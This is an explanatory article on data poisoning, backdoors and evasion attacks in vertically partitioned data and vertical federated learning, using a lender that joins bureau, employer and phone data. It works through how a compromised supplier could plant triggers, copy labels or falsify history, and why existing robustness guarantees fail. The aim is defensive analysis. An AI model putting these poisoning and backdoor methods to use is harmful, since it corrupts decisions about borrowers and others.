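# When one data source is compromised: attacks on vertically partitioned data

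## Data split by columns, and the attacks a model can face

Data are vertically partitioned when several holders each keep different properties of the same people or things. *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* (2025) uses as its standard case a bank that knows what the residents of a city earn and spend, and an online shop that knows what many of the same residents browse and buy. A model that uses data from both holders can predict better than one that uses either alone, but it also depends on both. An attacker who gains control of one holder's data may be able to choose a few of the figures in every record the model reads.

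Consider a lender that wants to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. It joins its own loan records with columns from a credit bureau, from a firm that collects job and salary data from employers, and from a phone company. With invented figures, the top of the table might look like this:

| | Lender: loan amount | Lender: term (months) | Bureau: open accounts | Bureau: missed payments | Employer data: months in job | Employer data: monthly pay | Phone: months with number | Phone: late bills | Label: defaulted |
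|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower 1 | 8,000 | 36 | 3 | 0 | 52 | 2,900 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Borrower 2 | 15,000 | 60 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2,100 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Borrower 3 | 4,500 | 24 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 2,400 | 30 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is an instance, here one borrower. Each column except the last is a feature, a measured property of the borrower, and the last column holds the label, the outcome the lender wants to predict. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, write the features as a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and the labels as a vector $y$ of length $n$. The lender's table has $d = 8$, and $n$ might be 50,000. Training fits a function that predicts the label from the eight features in a row. The lender then applies it to new applicants, whose labels nobody knows yet.

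A source is whoever or whatever supplies a fixed set of columns for all the rows. It need not be a company. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which each feature comes from a different sensor.

### Rows and columns

In a horizontal partition, each party has complete rows of the table for its own people, as when three regional lenders each hold all eight features and the labels for their own borrowers. In a vertical partition, the parties hold different columns for the same people. The lender's matrix then splits into four side-by-side blocks, $X = [X_1 \mid X_2 \mid X_3 \mid X_4]$, each with $n$ rows and two columns. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) gives a medical example in which one hospital diagnoses respiratory disease from lung radiographs and another from breathing tests.

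Whether data is split by rows or by columns determines how the parties can train a model together. Parties with the same columns can each train a copy of the same model on their own rows and let a server average the copies. Google trained a next-word predictor across mobile phones this way, and Bourgerie and colleagues describe this horizontal partition as the most studied kind. The lender and the phone company can't usefully average their models, because a weight that applies to loan amounts has no counterpart among phone bills. Instead, each prediction has to combine contributions from both companies.

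### Attacks before and after training

The standard terms for attacks on models are based on when the attack happens. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates the training stage from the deployment stage, when the finished model receives new data.

An evasion attack changes the data that a trained model receives so that its prediction is wrong. Someone with access to the phone company's systems might delete an applicant's record of late bills just before the lender requests it. A poisoning attack changes the data used to train the model. The same person could scramble the late-bill records of past borrowers, so that the lender trains a model with the wrong relationship between late bills and repayment. Poisoning can make the model less accurate overall or cause errors in a few chosen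 cases.

A backdoor attack alters both training data and test data. During training, the attacker plants a trigger, a pattern that the model learns to associate with one output, and later presents the trigger to get that output. The attacker might set "months with number" to 777 for a few hundred past borrowers who repaid, and then send 777 for an applicant who should be refused. The model behaves normally for applicants without the trigger, which makes the attack hard to notice. Vassilev and colleagues identify backdoors as the only class of attack in the literature that requires control of both training data and test data. Most outsiders would find this requirement hard to meet, but a supplier meets it by default because it delivers the same columns at both stages.

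The intruder at the phone company cannot change the lender's record of who defaulted, so any poisoning has to work through the features alone. This is usually called a clean-label attack, and it is the type Hammoudeh and Lowd mainly analyse. For the backdoor with the number 777, the attacker must also know or guess which past borrowers repaid.

To compare attacks one also needs a measure of their size. The $\ell_0$ count (strictly, the $\ell_0$ norm of the difference between two records) is the number of features that differ. Suppose borrower 2's phone columns change from 9 months and 5 late bills to 90 months and none. The difference between the old row and the new one is

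$$(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 81, -5),$$

which has two entries other than zero, so the count is 2. It would still be 2 if the months had changed from 9 to 10 and the bills from 5 to 4. An attack with a limit on this count is called sparse: it may change only a few features, but it may change those as far as it likes.

Counting changed features is a sensible measure for a table like the lender's. Adding up the sizes of the changes would mean comparing months with euros, and a rise of 100 in monthly pay would far outweigh the removal of five late bills. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that counting features avoids this problem when columns differ in type or scale. It also fits the structure of the data, since the phone company's systems can change at most two features for any one applicant.

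### Pooling the raw columns

The simplest way to use vertically partitioned data is to collect all the columns in one place. The bureau, the employer-data firm and the phone company send their raw columns to the lender, which matches them to its own borrowers by a shared identifier, adds the labels and trains any model it chooses. When a new applicant arrives, the lender requests the six outside figures, adds its own two and runs the model on its own machines.

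Here the lender sees all the data. It can check that no phone contract is older than the phone company, or compare the reported pay with a payslip. If it stops trusting a supplier, it can drop that supplier's columns and retrain on the rest. The suppliers don't need to see the model or the labels, though the credit bureau may already know many of the labels because lenders commonly report missed payments to bureaus.

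### Training without pooling

Suppliers may be unable to share raw data because of privacy law, or unwilling to for commercial reasons. Vertical federated learning (VFL) is a family of methods for training a joint model while each party's columns stay where they are. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) calls the party that owns the labels the active party and the others passive parties. In the running example, the lender is the active party and contributes two features as well as the labels, but an active party may contribute only labels.

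Before training, the parties must establish which rows belong together. They commonly use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that reveals which identifiers they share and nothing about the rest. Most research assumes a clean match. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on a public collection of 100,000 databases extracted from Wikidata. It drew samples of 1,000 databases, treated each database as a separate party, and examined the pairs that shared columns directly or through a chain of other databases. Only 0.2% of these pairs matched fully, record for record. Another 3.5% matched in part, 70.9% had columns in common but no identical records, and 25.4% had no columns in common.

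We can probably infer little about lenders from those figures. Nobody assembled the Wikidata databases for a joint model, and many of their rows describe things other than people. Wu and colleagues describe the favourable case, in which every record belongs to a user with an identifier that all parties hold, and they mention applications that match on phone numbers. The lender and its suppliers are close to that case, except that some borrowers will have no contract with the phone company.

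Once the rows line up, training proceeds in small steps, each on a handful of borrowers. The lender sends out the identifiers of the borrowers in the batch. Each passive party looks up its own features for them, feeds these into a local model, often called its bottom model, and obtains an embedding, a short vector of numbers that summarises the features for the task. It sends the embedding to the lender and keeps the features. The lender computes an embedding from its own two columns, joins all four, and passes the result through a top model that produces the prediction. If $G_k$ is party $k$'s bottom model, $x_k$ its part of the row and $F$ the top model, the prediction is

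$$\hat{y} = F\big(G_1(x_1),\, G_2(x_2),\, G_3(x_3),\, G_4(x_4)\big).$$

The lender compares $\hat{y}$ with the true label and computes the gradients, which measure how much and in what direction the error would change with a small change in each number. It uses some of them to adjust the top model. It sends each passive party the gradient for that party's embedding, which the party uses to adjust its own bottom model. The process then repeats with the next batch.

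A small example shows what the parties send each other. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and the top model adds the four numbers and converts their sum $z$ into a probability of default with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Recognised variants of VFL include both fixed top models like this one and trainable ones. Suppose also that a borrower repaid, so $y = 0$, and that the phone company's two features for this borrower, after rescaling, are 0.5 and 1.0, with current weights 0.6 and −0.2.

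The phone company computes $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.1$ and sends the result. The other three embeddings add up to 0.9, so the total is 1.0 and the predicted probability of default is 0.73, much too high for someone who repaid. With the usual loss function for yes-or-no outcomes, the gradient for the embedding is the prediction minus the label, 0.73, which the lender returns. The phone company multiplies this gradient by each of its features and by a step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the results from its weights, which become about 0.56 and −0.27. For the same borrower, it would now send 0.009 instead of 0.1, and the predicted risk would fall.

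Throughout this exchange the lender has seen one number from the phone company and neither of the features behind it. In *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN Training in Vertical Federated Learning*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues prove that the active party can be unable to reconstruct the features from what it receives. In the network they study, the passive party multiplies its features $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and sends $Wx$. For any rotation $U$ of the features, the weights $WU^{\top}$ and the features $Ux$ give the same product, because $WU^{\top}Ux = Wx$, and the two versions stay indistinguishable through every later update. Infinitely many sets of features therefore fit everything the active party receives. The result fails once the active party knows something about the features in advance, and Ye and colleagues also recover features that can only be 0 or 1. Their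 paper is about privacy, but the proof also implies that a lender without such knowledge cannot work back from the embeddings to check the phone company's figures.

Some VFL systems use decision trees instead of neural networks. These trees sort records by a series of questions, such as "more than two missed payments?". *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) points out that they have a good record on tables that mix numbers with categories. In the tree-based versions that Liu and colleagues survey, each party keeps the part of every tree that concerns its own features, and an aggregation step picks the best next question from the splitting information that all the parties send.

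### Making a prediction, and who sees the labels

After vertical training each party has only its own piece of the model, whereas in horizontal federated learning every party ends up with the whole model and can use it alone. To score a new applicant, the lender sends the applicant's identifier to all three suppliers, waits for each to return an embedding, adds its own, and runs the top model. If the phone company's server is down, the input is incomplete and the basic design can't make a prediction. Liu and colleagues list this dependence as a practical drawback and describe ways to train a substitute model that the active party can run by itself.

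The same dependence makes a suspect supplier hard to remove. Zhao, Lu and colleagues observe in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) that removing one party typically means rebuilding the whole system from scratch. A lender that had pooled raw columns could retrain by itself, but under VFL it needs the remaining suppliers to train again with it.

The labels stay with the lender in VFL, as they do under pooling. Zhao and colleagues go further and hold that a passive party need not know what the model predicts or how many possible outcomes there are. That is realistic for some partnerships, though a phone company supplying a lender could presumably guess. The protocol may also reveal the labels. In the worked example, the returned gradient is the prediction minus the label, so it is positive for every borrower who repaid and negative for every borrower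 who defaulted, and the phone company could read the outcomes from the signs. Labels are less obvious in the gradients of larger models, but researchers have inferred them from those too. The parties can counter this by exchanging embeddings and gradients under homomorphic encryption, which permits arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted. The encryption hides the numbers in transit but does not test whether the supplier computed them from true data.

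## What one compromised source can change, and how this differs from altering single records

A compromised supplier can enter any figures in its own columns but cannot change anyone else's. Hammoudeh and Lowd build a formal threat model on this, in which the attacker has complete control over only a few columns.

### The threat model

Let $X$ be the lender's true table, $y$ its labels, and $x$ the true record of a new applicant. The attacker replaces $X$ with a false table $X'$ and $x$ with a false record $x'$. The lender trains a model $f'$ on $X'$ and the genuine labels $y$, then applies it to $x'$. The attacker wins if $f'(x')$ differs from the applicant's true label.

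Let $A_{\mathrm{tr}}$ be the set of columns in which $X'$ differs from $X$ in at least one row, and $A_x$ the set of columns in which $x'$ differs from $x$. The attacker may make any changes that satisfy

$$|A_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup A_x| \le r.$$

The limit $r$ restricts only the number of columns the attacker can change. Within those columns, the attacker can set any value in any or all of the training rows, so falsifying one late-bill figure counts the same toward the limit as falsifying 50,000. A prediction has certified feature robustness $r$ if it stays correct under every attack within the limit. Hammoudeh and Lowd establish this property by training separate models on separate features. The definition applies to one applicant at a time, so a model can be safe for borrower 1 but vulnerable for borrower 2.

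The union counts a column once even if the attacker changes it at both stages. The phone company supplies columns 7 and 8 of the lender's table. If it falsifies both columns in the training data and again for a new applicant, then $A_{\mathrm{tr}} = A_x = \{7, 8\}$, and the union has two members, although adding the two counts would give four. Hammoudeh (2023), in the dissertation *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, calls this "no double counting". It makes sense here because an intruder who already controls a column doesn't need a second break-in to change it again.

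The lender does not know which columns are false. Hammoudeh and Lowd's model lets the attacker pick any $r$ columns, which is more than a real supplier could do. There are 28 ways to choose two columns from the lender's eight, and only four of those pairs belong to a single source. A guarantee for $r = 2$ has to hold for all 28, including pairs from different sources, such as "open accounts" and "late bills". It is therefore stronger than the lender needs against a rogue phone company, but it would not cover a supplier with three columns.

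In the main version of the model, the attacker cannot change the training labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd also define an extended version in which the attacker can flip them, and each flipped label counts as much toward the attacker's limit as a whole corrupted column. With a limit of three, an attacker could falsify three entire columns, flip three labels, or falsify one column and flip two labels.

Categorical data makes corrupted columns harder to count. Suppose the phone company also supplied each borrower's tariff, one of 12. Many learning methods need numbers, so the lender would turn the tariff into 12 columns, with a 1 in the column for the borrower's tariff and a 0 in the others. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that switching one category for another in a single record changes two of these columns. If the phone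 company scrambles the tariffs of thousands of borrowers, all 12 columns will differ somewhere in the table, and the attack has size 12 under Hammoudeh and Lowd's definition. A guarantee against two or three corrupted columns would not cover it, even though the supplier falsified only one property of each borrower.

### Attacks with a starting date

The same formula describes an attack during training, during use, or during both. If an intruder breaks into the phone company after the lender has trained its model, only the records of new applicants change, and $A_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is empty. If the phone company expels the intruder before the model goes into use, but the lender keeps the rows it collected in the meantime, $A_x$ is empty, and a model trained on false figures receives true ones for new applicants. An intruder who stays throughout can falsify both the training records and those of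 new applicants, which allows a backdoor.

A real break-in also begins on some particular day. Hammoudeh and Lowd's model has no dates in it, so a column with four months of false figures counts the same as one that is false from top to bottom. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure attacks by time instead. They give every training record a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection, and define the earliness of an attack as

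$$\tau = t_{\mathrm{end}} - t_{\mathrm{first}} + 1,$$

where $t_{\mathrm{end}}$ is the last period of data collection and $t_{\mathrm{first}}$ is the birth date of the oldest poisoned record.

Suppose the lender collects records on 10,000 borrowers over 40 months, 250 a month, and copies the phone columns as each borrower arrives. An intruder who takes over the phone company in month 37 has an earliness of $40 - 37 + 1 = 4$. The false figures reach 1,000 rows. The other 9,000 stay clean because the lender copied their phone columns before the intrusion.

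Wang and Feizi use this to build a defence. In its simplest form, the lender trains one model on each month's borrowers and takes a majority vote of the latest 24 models. The intruder can influence only the last four. If 18 of the 20 older models predict repayment and two predict default, those four can raise the vote for default to six at most, so the majority still predicts repayment. But Wang and Feizi assume that the applicant's record is genuine. If the intruder still controls the phone company when the applicant applies, all 24 models receive the false phone figures.

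The protection of old rows also depends on Wang and Feizi's assumption that the attacker cannot set birth dates directly. They test their defence on news headlines, where this is reasonable because someone might get a poisoned headline published now but could not publish it three years ago. The lender is less safe, because it may ask the phone company for the whole history again, perhaps to fill gaps or add a column. The intruder can then falsify all 10,000 rows, including those of borrowers from month 1. If the lender dated the rows by when it received them, the dates would be accurate, but every row would have the same recent date and voting by month would give no protection.

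Web data has a similar weakness. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes a "split-view" attack on datasets that consist of web addresses. After the list is compiled, an attacker takes over a listed page's expired domain and changes the content, so anyone who downloads the dataset later gets a different version from the one the compilers saw. The paper also describes an attack in which someone temporarily edits Wikipedia articles so that a snapshot captures the false text. An intruder who knew that the lender copies phone data on the first of each month could likewise falsify the figures for that day alone.

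Under VFL the lender has no copy of the phone columns, so an intruder who broke in yesterday can falsify their entire history the next time the parties train. The 9,000 clean rows in the example exist only if the data is pooled.

### Attacks on the record to be judged

Most research on altered test data considers an attacker who works on one record at a time. For each record, the attacker looks for the features that will change the prediction with the least effort, and these may differ from one record to the next. If a table has 50 columns and the attacker may change three, there are 19,600 sets of three columns to choose from for each record. An attacker who compromises a source with three columns can change only those three columns, whichever record is being altered.

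The sparse attacker can therefore make every change to a test record that the source can, and others that the source can't. The source will be unable to change the decision for some applicants. If borrower 1 has such a small loan and such a good record that the model would approve the loan whatever the phone columns contain, the phone company can't get it refused, but a sparse attacker could by changing the missed payments. A guarantee against any three altered features in a test record also covers the source at prediction time, provided the lender trained the model on clean data.

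A sparse attacker seems unrealistic in vertically partitioned data, because changing the loan amount for one applicant and the late bills for the next requires access to several companies. It is still a useful worst case for mathematical analysis.

Most tests of tabular models still alter records one at a time. AURORA, a tool from Silva and colleagues, runs five attack methods against a trained model without touching the training data, and each method must try to produce an altered version of every test record. It gives less weight to alterations that move a record beyond a set distance, because Silva and colleagues consider them implausible. This makes sense when the attacker is an outsider whose records must pass ordinary checks. But a supplier in a VFL system sends only embeddings, so it could base them on a 9,000-month phone contract without the lender seeing the figure. A good AURORA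 score is therefore weak evidence of safety against a compromised source, even at prediction time.

A universal perturbation resembles an attack through a compromised source. It is one fixed change that the attacker adds to every input, typically a faint pattern across all the pixels of an image. A compromised source can alter only its own columns, but it can change them differently for each record. The two attacks overlap only when the source shifts its columns by the same amounts in every record.

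In a patch attack, the attacker changes a connected block of pixels, like a sticker on a road sign. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat this as a restricted kind of sparse attack. The restriction makes guarantees easier to prove, because an image has far fewer possible blocks than sets of pixels. These guarantees can depend heavily on the block's shape. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one patch defence certified 72.7% of predictions against the most favourable shape of 24-pixel rectangle and none against the least favourable. A supplier's columns also form a block, but its position is fixed and known to the lender, so a lender with four suppliers has only four cases to consider. However, patch defences do not protect against false training data.

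### Attacks on the training table

The usual model of poisoning limits how many rows an attacker can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) lets the attacker insert or remove a bounded number of training records, and measures the attack by the number of records that appear in only one of the original and poisoned training sets. Changing a record counts as two, since it removes the old version and inserts a new one.

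Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and 50 columns, for a total of 500,000 cells. A compromised source that supplies three of the columns can change three cells in every row, which is 30,000 cells, or 6% of the table. An attacker who can poison 1% of the rows can change all 50 cells in each of 100 rows, which is 5,000 cells.

| Attacker | Training rows it can change | Training cells it can change | Labels | Features it can change in a test record |
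|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source with 3 columns | 10,000 | 30,000 | No | The same 3 each time |
| Poisoner of 1% of rows | 100 | 5,000 | Yes | None |
| Sparse attacker with a limit of 3 | None | None | No | Any 3, chosen anew each time |

Each of the two training attackers can do something the other can't. The row poisoner can invent a borrower with high pay, no missed payments and a default, which no single supplier could do. The compromised source can make every phone contract in the table look twice as long, which the row poisoner can't do because it can change only a small share of the rows. Counting the cells each attacker can change isn't enough to tell which is more dangerous, because a row poisoner who also controls labels may do more harm with each cell.

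Guarantees about rows are of little use against a compromised source. By Levine and Feizi's measure, changing three columns throughout the table is an attack of size 20,000, because each of the 10,000 altered rows counts as one removal and one insertion. Their method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or removals on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is a little under 1% of its training images. On CIFAR-10, the figure was nine, or about 0.02%. For tables, Hammoudeh certified half of the test predictions of house prices and of life expectancy against changes to 1% of the training rows. Wang and Feizi observe that the number of rows a defence can tolerate may be 0.1% of the dataset or less. Even the intruder who arrived in month 37 and reached only 1,000 of the 10,000 rows is well past all of these limits.

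Levine and Feizi sort the training rows into groups with a fixed formula, train one model on each group, and let the models vote. An inserted row lands in one group, so it can change only one vote, and the prediction stays the same if the winning margin is wide enough. When a source falsifies a column, it falsifies part of every row in every group. Defences of this kind then fail because the attacker could change every vote, so the margin no longer guarantees the prediction.

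Defences against sparse test attacks fail for a different reason. The leading method, randomized ablation, hides most of a record's features at random, runs the model on the rest, and repeats this up to 100,000 times. If only three features are false, many of the repetitions will hide all three, and one can use their share to calculate a guarantee that holds with high probability. But the calculation compares two records under one fixed model. A source that also altered the training data has changed the model, so its influence remains even when the false features are hidden.

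Using both kinds of defence together would not protect a lender from this attack. Suppose one covers three altered features in a test record and the other covers 100 inserted or removed training rows. At best, the pair would cover an attack that stays within both limits. The compromised source alters exactly three features in the test record, but it has changed all 10,000 training rows. Hammoudeh and Lowd reject the combination for this reason. Using the row defence alone would not help either, because its guarantee does not cover even one altered feature in the test record.

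A guarantee can lapse without an attack succeeding. The lender's predictions may still be right, but the lender can no longer prove it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd know of one earlier defence that covers training and test changes together, a method called RAB by Weber and colleagues. It allows changes in every row but limits their combined size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the training data. The largest limit that Weber and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 was at most 3. If that limit applied to the table above, with every column rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a source could shift all 30,000 of its cells by 0.01 and stay within it, since $\sqrt{30{,}000 \times 0.01^2} \approx 1.7$. A shift of 0.02 gives about 3.5, which exceeds the limit. RAB would thus protect against a source that changes its figures by 1% of their range, but not against one that makes them up.

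### Which changes do harm

The number of corrupted columns does not measure the damage. If the phone company starts reporting contract lengths in weeks instead of months, for both past borrowers and new applicants, every value in the column changes but the lender loses nothing. A decision tree that would have split contracts at 12 months now splits them at 52 weeks.

This holds for any reversible recoding $\varphi$, as long as the source applies it in both training and testing. For every model $f$ of the true values, the model $g(z) = f(\varphi^{-1}(z))$ makes the same predictions from the recoded values, but the learner must be flexible enough to find $g$. A linear model can adjust its weights for a change of units, but it would have difficulty fitting a code that turned 1 into 17 and 2 into 4. A tree would need more splits and more data for such a code.

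A recoding does harm when training and prediction use different codings. If the lender trained on months and the phone company later switches to weeks, every applicant seems to have been a customer for more than four times as long. If the switch happens partway through the training data, 52 means a year in some rows and more than four years in others, and the learner can tell them apart only if the table includes dates.

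This invented example compares the main cases. Suppose defaults and repayments are equally common. The other suppliers' columns together give one yes-or-no signal that is right for 80% of borrowers. The phone column is also a yes-or-no signal, and its errors are unrelated to those of the other columns. Its true values match the outcome for 90% of borrowers in one version of the example and for 50%, no better than chance, in the other. The learner has plenty of data and always finds the best rule.

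| Phone column in training | Phone column at test | Accuracy if the true column is 90% right | Accuracy if the true column is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 90% | 80% |
| Swapped (0 for 1, 1 for 0) | Swapped | 90% | 80% |
| True | Swapped | 10% | 80% |
| Coin flips | Coin flips | 80% | 80% |
| True | Coin flips | 50% | 80% |
| Copy of the label | Coin flips | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of the label | Opposite of the label | 0% | 0% |

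In the first row, the phone column is right 90% of the time and disagrees with the other columns for 260 of every 1,000 borrowers. The phone column is right in 180 of those cases and the other columns are right in 80, so the best rule always follows the phone column and is also right 90% of the time.

Replacing a column with coin flips in both the training and test data removes only the accuracy that column added. The coin flips have no connection to the outcome, so the trained model ignores them and relies on the other columns. Accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, or not at all if the column was useless to begin with. If the column was useful, adding noise only at test time reduces accuracy far more, because the model still relies on that column. Falsifying the training data as well would therefore have helped the lender.

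Copying the label is the most harmful of these changes. During training, the phone company sends 1 for every past borrower who defaulted and 0 for every one who repaid. Predictions from the honest sources' columns are wrong for 200 of every 1,000 borrowers, so the best rule on the training data uses only the phone column. At test time, the phone company sends the opposite of the truth, and every prediction is wrong. If the lender had dropped the phone column, its accuracy would have stayed at 80%.

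Real learners may not go quite so far. A random forest, for example, considers only some of the columns at each split, so part of it will still depend on honest data. A lender that holds the raw columns might also notice one that predicts default perfectly. But the attacker doesn't need a perfect copy. If the phone column matches the label in a share $p$ of the training rows, the learner sides with it against the other columns whenever

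$$0.2\,p > 0.8\,(1 - p),$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 0.8. A copy with errors in a tenth of the rows would take over the model just as completely, and it would look like an unusually good supplier.

This attack requires knowing the labels. A phone company that has not seen the outcomes can only guess them from its own records, so its column can match them no more often than its best guess does. If that guess is right 65% of the time, the learner relies on the other columns, and accuracy stays at 80% whatever the phone company sends later. A supplier with a useless column can gain influence only by using the labels, but one whose true column is already 90% right can do great damage without them by swapping its values at test time.

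If the phone company sent the outcomes it knew and coin flips for the other borrowers, it would need to know more than 60% of the outcomes to match the label in over 80% of rows. It may need to know far fewer if the column can hold more than two values. The phone company could send the trigger 777 for some borrowers it knows repaid, a second trigger, 778, for some it knows defaulted, and true figures for everyone else. The learner can then learn that each code always matches one outcome, and the phone company can send either code for any applicant it chooses.

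To make every prediction wrong at test time, as in the last row of the table, the attacker would have to know which applicants will default, which nobody can know. If its guesses were right 65% of the time, it could lower accuracy to 35%. An attacker that wants one particular applicant approved doesn't need to predict defaults and can just send the value that stood for repayment in training. Getting the past outcomes is therefore the main obstacle, and it is a smaller one for the credit bureau than for the phone company, which would have to buy, steal or infer them.

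## Which real data-sharing arrangements have this weakness

An intruder could do more damage at a credit bureau than at a phone company because the bureau holds records of so many past outcomes. Five questions cover most of the other differences between suppliers.

1. Does one source supply the same columns for all records? If not, it can corrupt its own rows but nobody else's.
2. Does it supply them for both training and prediction? A source that takes part only in training can plant a backdoor but can't send the trigger itself later, and one that takes part only in prediction can't plant a backdoor at all.
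3. Can it revise history? An intruder who arrives late can still falsify early rows if the model's owner asks for old figures again or never had a copy.
4. Does it know the task or the labels? A source that knows past outcomes can turn its column into a copy of them.
5. Does any other source carry the same information? If so, the owner can compare the two and can drop a suspect supplier at less cost.

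An arrangement has this weakness only if one source fills the same columns for every record. The weakness is worse if that source takes part in both stages, revises past data or knows the labels, and milder if a second source supplies the same information.

| Arrangement | Status | Same columns for all? | Training and prediction? | Can revise history? | Knows task or labels? | Same information elsewhere? |
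|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring with bureau data | Live | Yes | Yes | Yes | Task and many labels | Partly, at other bureaus |
| Business lending with invoice data | Live, through VFL | Yes, for shared customers | Yes | Yes | Probably the task | Partly, in the bank's records |
| Insurance with wearable or health data | Example in a paper | Yes, for shared clients | Yes | Yes | Clinic may know some labels | Little |
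| Advertising with a social network's data | Example in papers | Yes, for shared users | Yes | Yes | Probably the task, perhaps some labels | Partly, in browsing histories |
| Hospital records joined across providers | Example in a paper | Yes, for shared patients | Yes | Yes | Often both | Partly, in other tests |
| Sensor network | Live networks, but the model is an example in a paper | Yes | Yes | Not if the network stores readings on arrival | May produce the labels itself | Often, at nearby sensors |
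| Bought-in data or embeddings | Hypothetical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually neither | Rarely in a comparable form |
| Hospitals pooling different patients | For contrast | No | For its own patients | For its own patients | Both | Not for the same patients |
| Text from many websites | For contrast | No | Mostly training | For its own pages | No labels to know | Often |

The evidence is strongest for credit scoring, where a regulator has published detailed findings about one bureau. Most answers for the examples taken from papers are inferred from how the parties divide the data.

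### Credit bureaus and invoices

Equifax, one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus, sells credit scores and the attributes behind them, which are figures calculated from a person's file, such as the age of the oldest account. Lenders can use these attributes in their own models, and Equifax (2022) mentions some lenders that create their own scores from its data. Such a model uses the bureau's columns for each new applicant and must have been trained on similar columns for past borrowers. The training data may come from an archive rather than the system that answers live requests, so a fault in one does not always reach the other.

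Equifax can also change figures it has already delivered. After an error in 2022, it sent lenders corrected scores for three weeks of past applications, and sent corrected data to lenders that calculate their own scores. An intruder could send false figures the same way, and lenders used to receiving corrections would have little reason to question them.

Two other nationwide bureaus collect the same kind of information. Equifax notes that lenders sometimes use scores from several sources, along with savings, employment status and debt-to-income ratio. A lender that buys from only one bureau has no second set of figures to check the first against.

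The credit bureau depends on its own suppliers. Banks, card companies and debt collectors, which US law calls furnishers, report accounts to it. Each furnisher reports on its own customers, so a dishonest one can corrupt only some people's files. Bankruptcy records are more exposed. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2025), found in a consent order against Equifax that the company took these records from a public-records vendor whose data it did not meaningfully audit, monitor or test. An intruder at that vendor could falsify bankruptcy status across Equifax's files, and a lender might not know that the vendor exists.

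The US federal courts offer cheap electronic access to their own records, which gave Equifax a second source of bankruptcy data. But Equifax's policies did not call for staff to check those records, even when a consumer sent documents that contradicted the vendor.

The CFPB also found that Equifax let some furnishers submit batch files that could overwrite information already corrected. Its order requires Equifax to write rules for detecting illogical replies from furnishers in disputes, and to track which furnishers have problems so persistent that Equifax should stop using their data. These measures should catch careless furnishers, but an attacker who sent plausible figures might pass both checks, and the tracking depends on consumers noticing errors and complaining.

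VFL is also used in lending. Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Chinese bank WeBank, report that the bank works with an invoice agency to train financial risk models for its business customers. As in any standard VFL system, the agency keeps its raw data and takes part in every prediction, so it could falsify years of invoices before the next round of training. The agency would probably guess that the bank wants to predict repayment, but it would not necessarily know which firms had defaulted. The bank might notice invented sales if a firm's customers pay into an account there, but otherwise it would have little to check the invoices against.

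### Insurers, retailers and hospitals

Zhao and colleagues illustrate VFL with an insurer that judges applicants with help from a maker of wearable devices and a healthcare centre. Both suppliers would have agreed to take part in training and prediction, so either could plant a backdoor and later use it.

The insurer need not tell either supplier what the model predicts. The wearable maker knows how far its customers walk but may never learn who made a claim. The healthcare centre, however, sees many of the illnesses that lead to claims, so for some kinds of insurance it could work out a large share of the labels from its own files, which puts it in a position close to the credit bureau's.

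Not every client owns a device, which further limits the wearable maker. If 30% of clients own one and the insurer fills in a standard value for the rest, the maker controls its columns in 30% of the rows, still far more than the row-based guarantees in the previous section allow.

Insurance pricing can also depend on data from credit bureaus. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pa. AG settles lawsuit with credit reporting agency Equifax for inaccurate reports* (2024) describes how Equifax's error in 2022 raised the cost of insurance policies as well as loans. An insurer that buys figures from a credit bureau therefore has this weakness even if it doesn't use wearables or joint training.

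In advertising, Ye and colleagues give the example of an online retailer that knows what people browse and order, and a social network that holds their profiles. The retailer wants to recommend products, using the orders as labels. Liu and colleagues describe a similar design in which two platforms with different ratings build a recommender together. Both papers describe what companies could do, and neither names specific companies.

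If the social network also shows the retailer's adverts, it sees who clicks on them, and it may learn who bought something if the retailer reports sales back to measure a campaign. It could also have a motive to attack, since it can sell more advertising if the model predicts that its users will buy. The retailer's own browsing histories offer some protection for predictions about regular customers, but a prediction about someone who has never visited the shop would depend almost entirely on the network's columns.

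The example from Bourgerie and colleagues, in which one hospital has lung radiographs and another has breathing tests, differs mainly in the fifth question. Both tests bear on the same disease, so a model that lost one could still learn something from the other. But they are poor checks on each other, because a patient can have abnormal breathing and a clear radiograph for medical reasons, and a doctor who saw both results would not conclude that somebody had tampered with the records. Two copies of the same measurement would be much better for catching false data.

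Hospitals also know more about the outcome than most passive parties do. The hospital that takes the radiographs may also record the diagnosis that the model has to predict. Hospitals routinely amend old records, so a change to last year's results would not in itself look suspicious.

### Sensors and bought-in embeddings

The sensor network described by Hammoudeh and Lowd is the clearest example of one source per column. Two features of real networks help the defender. If a central computer stores each reading as it arrives, someone who tampers with a sensor in May can't change April's readings. Readings from nearby sensors also tend to rise and fall together, so a sudden jump at one sensor stands out.

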